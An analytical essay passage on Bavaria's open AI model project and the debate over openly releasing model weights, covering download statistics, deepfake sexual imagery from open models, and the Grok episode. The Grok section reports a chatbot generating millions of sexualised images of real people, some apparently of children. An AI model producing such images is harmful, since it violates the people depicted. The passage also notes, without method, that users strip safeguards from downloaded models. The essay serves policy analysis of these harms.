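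The Bavarian government announced the purchase of the main hardware in April 2026. FAU's *Milestone for Bavaria’s AI campaign* (2026) gives the price as €54.5 million and the number of new Nvidia processors as 1,024, which brings the project's total to about 1,400. Tagesschau, the news programme of Germany's public broadcaster ARD, covered the investment in May. According to MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Bavaria’s AI Initiative on Tagesschau* (2026), Ommer said on the programme that too many AI systems rely on costly hardware and that more efficient methods would let start-ups and smaller organisations benefit.

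The project officially began in May 2026, and its first phase runs for 15 months, until summer 2027. The new processors were due to be ready by October 2026. FAU promised the project's teams exclusive use of them from that autumn. MCML's *Development of a New AI Foundation Model* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for access by researchers, presumably those outside the project.

The government intends to make the model open, but has given few details. In February 2026 the science ministry told a member of the state parliament that the model would be documented and accessible as open source, without "restrictive gatekeeping", so that anyone could use and develop it further. The answer, printed in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 10.02.2026* (2026), mentions neither weights nor a licence. Nobody can develop a model much further without its weights, so the promise makes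 little sense unless the ministry means to publish them. The surgical videos may be an obstacle, because the project would have to ensure that published weights revealed nothing about patients.

Buying 1,024 Nvidia processors is compatible with staying out of the scaling race, because that is probably too few to train the largest models in a reasonable time. If each new processor performs 0.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, together they manage roughly 8 × 10²² a day. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong Chinese open-weight model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would take the Bavarian machines about two and a half months. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which is speculative, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take them about 17 years.

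So Bavaria isn't competing with the leading AI firms, and the whole purchase costs less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day. The project fits Ommer's view that a large general model has to come before compact ones. But it shows that his alternative needs tens of millions of euros of public money, and that the state now has to ration access itself. Its open call drew more than 90 proposals, and the ministry described the resources as oversubscribed.

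### Who publishes the leading open models in 2026

Open models have spread much as Ommer hoped, but European developers have contributed little to that spread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. It assigned each model to the region where its developer is headquartered and excluded image generators.

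| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Automated systems inflate download counts, but the number of new models built on earlier ones shows the same pattern. In January 2024, 58 per cent of these derivatives started from a European model, mostly from the French company Mistral. By February 2026, only 4 per cent did, while 70 per cent started from a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 69 per cent. Open release has therefore not prevented concentration among open models. Interconnects AI calls their adoption "brutally concentrated", even though far more developers compete in open models than in closed ones.

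The best open models are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A Hugging Face report, summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), puts the delay at two to five months.

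The real delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Ommer also wanted open models to run on ordinary hardware, and these leading ones are too large for that. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at half a byte each would fill 550 gigabytes, or the memory of 18 top gaming cards.

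Companies can also stop releasing their models openly. Meta's Llama was once the most popular open model family, but Epoch AI lists the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's servers. Alibaba has done the same with some of its larger Qwen models. Political loyalties may also affect which models researchers use. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models in 37.1 per cent of cases, compared with 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. Cost, language and familiarity could explain much of that gap, so it doesn't prove that Western researchers distrust these models.

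People who are content with an existing model now depend less on foreign companies, which cannot take the weights back. But much of the dependence for future models has moved from American companies to Chinese ones, and Nvidia still supplies the processors in Bavaria. In July 2026, Wellein and colleagues listed models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral on the state's own service for researchers, and none were German. The service runs on a Bavarian university's computers and stores neither questions nor answers. If one of the five developers stopped publishing models, researchers could keep using those already installed.

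## Misuse: the objection to releasing models openly, and the replies

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so a university can keep using an open model whatever the developer later decides, and so can a man who wants to make fake nude pictures of a colleague. Users can also remove the safeguards on a downloaded model. Because the model runs on the user's own machine, no provider sees the requests, so none can notice a pattern of abuse and close the account.

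Ommer's preference for small models strengthens this objection. If an open model needs a data centre, a hosting company can refuse to run it, but anyone with a gaming computer can run Stable Diffusion at home. Local use does leave privacy and control with the user, as MCML presents it in its 2026 film about Ommer, but harassers get the same privacy as hospitals do.

### The critics of 2022

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew of MIT made the case in detail soon after the release, on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. They compared Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. OpenAI had filtered the training data, brought in outside testers, screened prompts and pictures, suspended suspicious users and kept the weights secret. The three knew of no clear case of anyone producing particularly offensive pictures with DALL-E 2. Stability AI had planned to give Stable Diffusion's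 weights to approved applicants on 22 August, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. Less than five months after OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, anyone could run a comparable model without restrictions.

Casper and colleagues worried most about sexual pictures of real people. Forgers could already make these with Photoshop or earlier AI tools, but they needed skill, time or a large collection of pictures of the victim. Stable Diffusion made most of that unnecessary. Casper and colleagues conceded that such generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that every delay gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. They wanted developers to build narrower models, limit access and show that the benefits outweighed the harm. They doubted that image generators had any fundamental benefit beyond entertainment.

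That last judgement is too harsh. One reader replied that game developers and interior designers would use the models in their work, and that amateur artists who could not afford paid services would use them too. The reader added that legislators and the police should deal with the harm.

The critics are also only partly right to call Stable Diffusion a "copycat" of DALL-E 2. Stability AI named DALL-E 2 as a principal inspiration, but Ommer's group had published latent diffusion in 2021, before OpenAI's paper. The critics thought restraint would work best on a technology's originators, so by their reasoning this gives the group more responsibility. They also thought that publishing the details of training already makes any limit on access ineffective. Applied strictly, that rule would have kept not only the weights but also the 2021 paper and much university research on AI unpublished.

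In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office, asking them to restrict access to open generative models. She cited degrading pornography that users of the forum 4chan had made with Stable Diffusion. Ryan Khurana, who worked for the AI company WOMBO.ai, replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses. He argued that the law should punish the person who breaks it, and the toolmaker only if it built the tool for that purpose. This argument works for Photoshop, where forgeries were slow to make and fairly few, but less well when one person can produce thousands of pictures at home and no company has a record of who made them.

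In a column that the Taipei Times carried in August 2022, Parmy Olson agreed with Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, that monopolies should not be the only gatekeepers of AI. But she objected to the phrase "democratizing AI", because democracy depends on governance and she saw little oversight of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions, which would still leave 10,000 in every million without them.

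Casper and colleagues blamed OpenAI and Stability AI, Eshoo complained about Stability AI, and Olson argued with Mostaque. None of these critics was answering Ommer, whose best-known reply was to companies that kept their models closed.

### A handful of firms

Ommer told LMU in July 2023 that withholding models for safety would leave research to a few technology companies. That is a real drawback of secrecy, but it doesn't make fake pornography any less harmful, so someone who accepts both points still has to weigh them against each other.

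The critics agree with Ommer more than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody should trust a few executives to look after transformative AI on everyone's behalf, and they called for "meaningful democratization". They meant public control over what companies build, whereas Ommer means that everyone can have a copy. Having a copy makes its owner independent, but victims of fake pictures still have no say.

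Developers could instead give only vetted researchers access to the weights, which would address part of Ommer's concern. But the leak of August 2022 shows how easily such an arrangement can fail, and restricted access would not help the small firms and ordinary users he also has in mind.

### Development that will hardly stop

In re:publica's interview *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (April 2023), Ommer said that development was taking place worldwide and would "therefore hardly stop". He concluded that society needed a broad discussion of how it did and did not want to use generative AI. In his newspaper essay of January 2025, he noted that China had overtaken the rest of the world in the number of papers in leading AI publications. He wrote that if Europe stood still, it would not stop anyone else and might become the plaything of foreign powers.

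As a forecast, this has held up well, since Chinese companies have gone on to release many strong open models. But it is a reply to people who want to stop the technology, and Casper and colleagues were asking for a delay. If a release brings a harmful tool forward by a year, people will suffer a year of harm they would otherwise have escaped. Olson thought someone else would have released such a model if Stability AI had not. She was probably right, but nobody can say how much later that would have happened.

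The argument also sets no limit on what should be released. Researchers all over the world work on dangerous viruses too, but few people conclude that everyone should have samples. Ommer needs a further reason to think that image models are safe enough to release openly.

### The right time to release

In the same interview, Ommer said that when the group published Stable Diffusion in 2022, the technology was not yet good enough for people to commonly mistake its images for real ones. It therefore seemed the right time to open up research and make the public aware of what was coming.

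Olson's tests in the week of the release partly support him. Most of her pictures of Boris Johnson and Tom Cruise looked fake, though she thought some might convince more gullible people. But the quality on the day of release is a poor guide to the risk, because people can keep improving a model once they have the weights. Olson noted at the time that anyone with enough pictures of Donald Trump could retrain the model to make better fakes of him. A sexual picture can also humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

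AI-generated images did not stay harmlessly unconvincing for long. LMU's July 2023 portrait includes one that had won the photographer Boris Eldagsen a prestigious competition. The jury had not known how he made it.

Ommer's reason for releasing a model in 2022 has become a reason for caution now that generated images are convincing. The public no longer needs an open release to learn that pictures can be fake, and a new model could deceive people from its first day. One could defend a release today on other grounds, for example that similar models are already available. Ommer's 2025 essay doesn't return to the question of timing.

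### Existing problems and existing laws

In that essay, Ommer acknowledged that powerful AI carries a danger of misuse. He compared AI to a magnifying glass that makes existing problems more obvious, such as biased data and the way social networks compete for attention. He said Europe could already intervene, above all through the Digital Services Act, but had difficulty enforcing its rules consistently.

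The Digital Services Act requires online platforms in the EU to deal with illegal content that people report to them, and the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Authorities can therefore use it where people share fake pictures or the models that make them. It does little about someone who makes pictures at home and keeps them or sends them privately. That leaves the criminal law, which the police can enforce only after they find the offender.

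Developers may also be criminally liable under German law. Haimerl (2026), in *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, summarises a study by researchers at the University of Passau and a Bavarian public prosecutor. They found that users who generate this material are the main offenders, but people who provide an AI system can be guilty of aiding them if they act with knowledge and intent. Running the system on foreign servers or banning such use in the terms of use does not protect providers, and a ban may even show that the developer knew of the risk. A licence that prohibits certain uses, like Stable Diffusion's, is therefore not a complete defence. However, a general image model released with a filter is very different from the study's extreme case, a model trained specifically to depict abuse.

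### Sexual images made with open models

Fake sexual images are the best-documented harm from open models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, studied one dark-web forum for a month and found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. It found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures show a steep rise, but they include only what the analysts found and do not separate material made with open models from material made with closed ones.

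*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, connects the harm to open models more directly. The researchers searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants fine-tuned to imitate a particular real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the variants, 96 per cent depicted women, some of them celebrities but others with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The variants were based on Stable Diffusion and on Flux, the model family from the company that former members of Ommer's group founded. An ordinary home computer with a good graphics card was enough to make one.

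Download counts don't measure how many images people made, and not every variant served a sexual purpose, though many of the descriptions signalled one. Even so, people had targeted thousands of individuals by fine-tuning models cheaply on home hardware, which is exactly what Ommer values being able to do. The hosting sites' rules already prohibited such use. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. A website can make harmful variants harder to find, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

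Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani described a less obvious harm in *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, an October 2024 interview with Tech Brew. Police try to rescue children who appear in images of abuse. When they receive large numbers of generated images, they can't tell which ones show a real child, and they may spend their time looking for someone who doesn't exist. Bommasani cited an IWF figure for a tenfold rise in such material within about a year and a half, and said police capacity would not grow as much. The figure probably refers to AI-generated material, since the IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds rose by only about 6 per cent from 2023 to 2024. Bommasani added that much of the generated material came from open models such as Stable Diffusion.

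So Ommer's magnifying glass is a poor comparison here. A magnifying glass leaves the object the same size, and this problem has grown.

### Grok, a model under company control

The worst publicly known episode of this kind, however, involved a model on a company's own servers. Around the turn of 2026, users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would turn ordinary photographs of people into revealing ones. They flooded the platform with these images for weeks, and some showed minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, so the total is not comparable with the IWF's counts of criminal material.

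Grok's operator could see every request and change the system at any time, means of control that Stable Diffusion's developers gave up. For weeks it did not use them effectively. OpenAI had the same means with DALL-E 2 and apparently prevented nearly all such pictures. The safety of a closed model therefore depends on how much the company running it wants to prevent misuse. Grok's connection to a social network also made it easier to misuse than a downloaded model, because users needed no technical skill and could publish the result at once.

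But outsiders could at least put pressure on X, which nobody could have done with a model on thousands of home computers. X first restricted the function to paying users, though Steffen Herbold, who led the Passau study, doubted that this was enough. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the kind of enforcement Ommer had called for a year earlier.

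### Marginal risk, for images and for cyberattacks

To judge how much harm open release itself causes, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to measure its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it was before open models and how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added harm, considers how easily society could defend itself against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. A criminal's use of an open model does not show added harm if the criminal could have used a search engine or a closed model just as easily.

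Open models clearly fail this test on sexual images. Fake pornography existed before 2022, but open models made it much cheaper to produce, and neither the police nor the platforms had adequate defences. Bommasani said in 2024 that images of child abuse and intimate pictures of real people were almost the only cases with comprehensive evidence of marginal risk.

The harm a release adds depends heavily on its date, though. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, the alternative for someone who wanted to misuse it was laborious editing. Someone who wants to misuse a new model in 2026 could instead use Stable Diffusion, one of its thousands of variants, or any carelessly run company service. A new open image model of similar quality may therefore add very little harm, because nobody can withdraw the old ones. This gives later developers a better defence than the first ones had, but it also means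 that a series of releases can do great harm even if each one adds only a little.

It is harder to judge how much open models add to the danger of cyberattacks. Bommasani pointed out that a state may be able to build its own model and so gain little from an open one, whereas a small group of criminals might gain much more. Such a group could run an open model without any provider noticing, and if attacks became cheaper there would probably be more of them. But the open model would add less to the danger if the group could manage with a stolen account for a closed model, at least until the company discovered the theft and cut it off.

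Defenders can also use open models to find weaknesses in their own systems and then repair them. A woman whose photographs are online has no comparable way to protect herself from sexual images made with them. The case against open release therefore looks weaker for cyberattacks than for sexual images, though that would change if a model found weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them.

### More capable models

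Models are improving quickly, and the best open ones trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open one will probably have it soon after unless developers change what they release. Casper and colleagues had this in mind in 2022, when they called the image models a warning about what might happen with far more powerful systems.

Ommer's case needs further argument before it applies to such systems. A false or degrading picture can ruin someone's life, but it harms a limited number of people, and a court can punish the person who made it. Punishment is a much weaker answer if one user could cause thousands of deaths. Bommasani said in 2024 that studies by OpenAI, the research institute RAND and Britain's AI Safety Institute had generally found that AI models gave someone planning a biological weapon no significant advantage over a search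 engine. Those studies tested models that developers have long since surpassed, so they give no reason to assume that future open models will be harmless.

Many of the models Ommer wants would raise few worries about misuse. A compact program that reads a hospital's scans, for example, is of little use to an attacker. The objection is stronger against large general models, which he also wants to be open. His claim that development will hardly stop is also a problem, because it would justify releasing any model.

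Ommer has only partly addressed more capable systems. In his 2025 essay, he warned that greater knowledge and intelligence would not automatically make models behave sensibly, and that understanding how powerful models reach their decisions would become crucial. But in that essay he did not name a level of ability above which developers should withhold a model's weights.

The subject came up again in September 2026, after an employee resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive called for slower development of powerful models. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) collects nine experts' responses to that call, including Ommer's. The Science Media Center, which published the statements, summarised the experts as supporting regulation and evaluation and considering the risks real but hard to measure. In the same week, the German news channel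 n-tv published *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (Stoppel, 2026), a thought experiment about human extinction. Ommer spoke to the channel about the debate and explained why human misuse was, in MCML's words, "the most tangible risk today".

This ranking of the dangers is reasonable given the evidence on sexual images, but it is awkward for an advocate of open release. Anyone who mainly fears what people will do with AI has to care who can use a model unobserved, whereas the fear that a superintelligent machine will escape human control applies most to the largest models in a few companies' data centres. Ommer could reply that Grok's users did their damage on a company's servers, and that secrecy would not have stopped them. He would be right, but this doesn't explain why developers should publish weights they can never take back.

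He came closer to an answer in a radio interview with WDR 5 that month, which MCML announced under a heading about why AI systems need external review. Open weights make such a review easier, since any expert can examine the model without asking the company. But an open model would have to be reviewed before its release. If experts find a dangerous ability in a company-run model a week after release, the company can switch the model off, whereas the developer of an open model can only leave the ability out of the next version.
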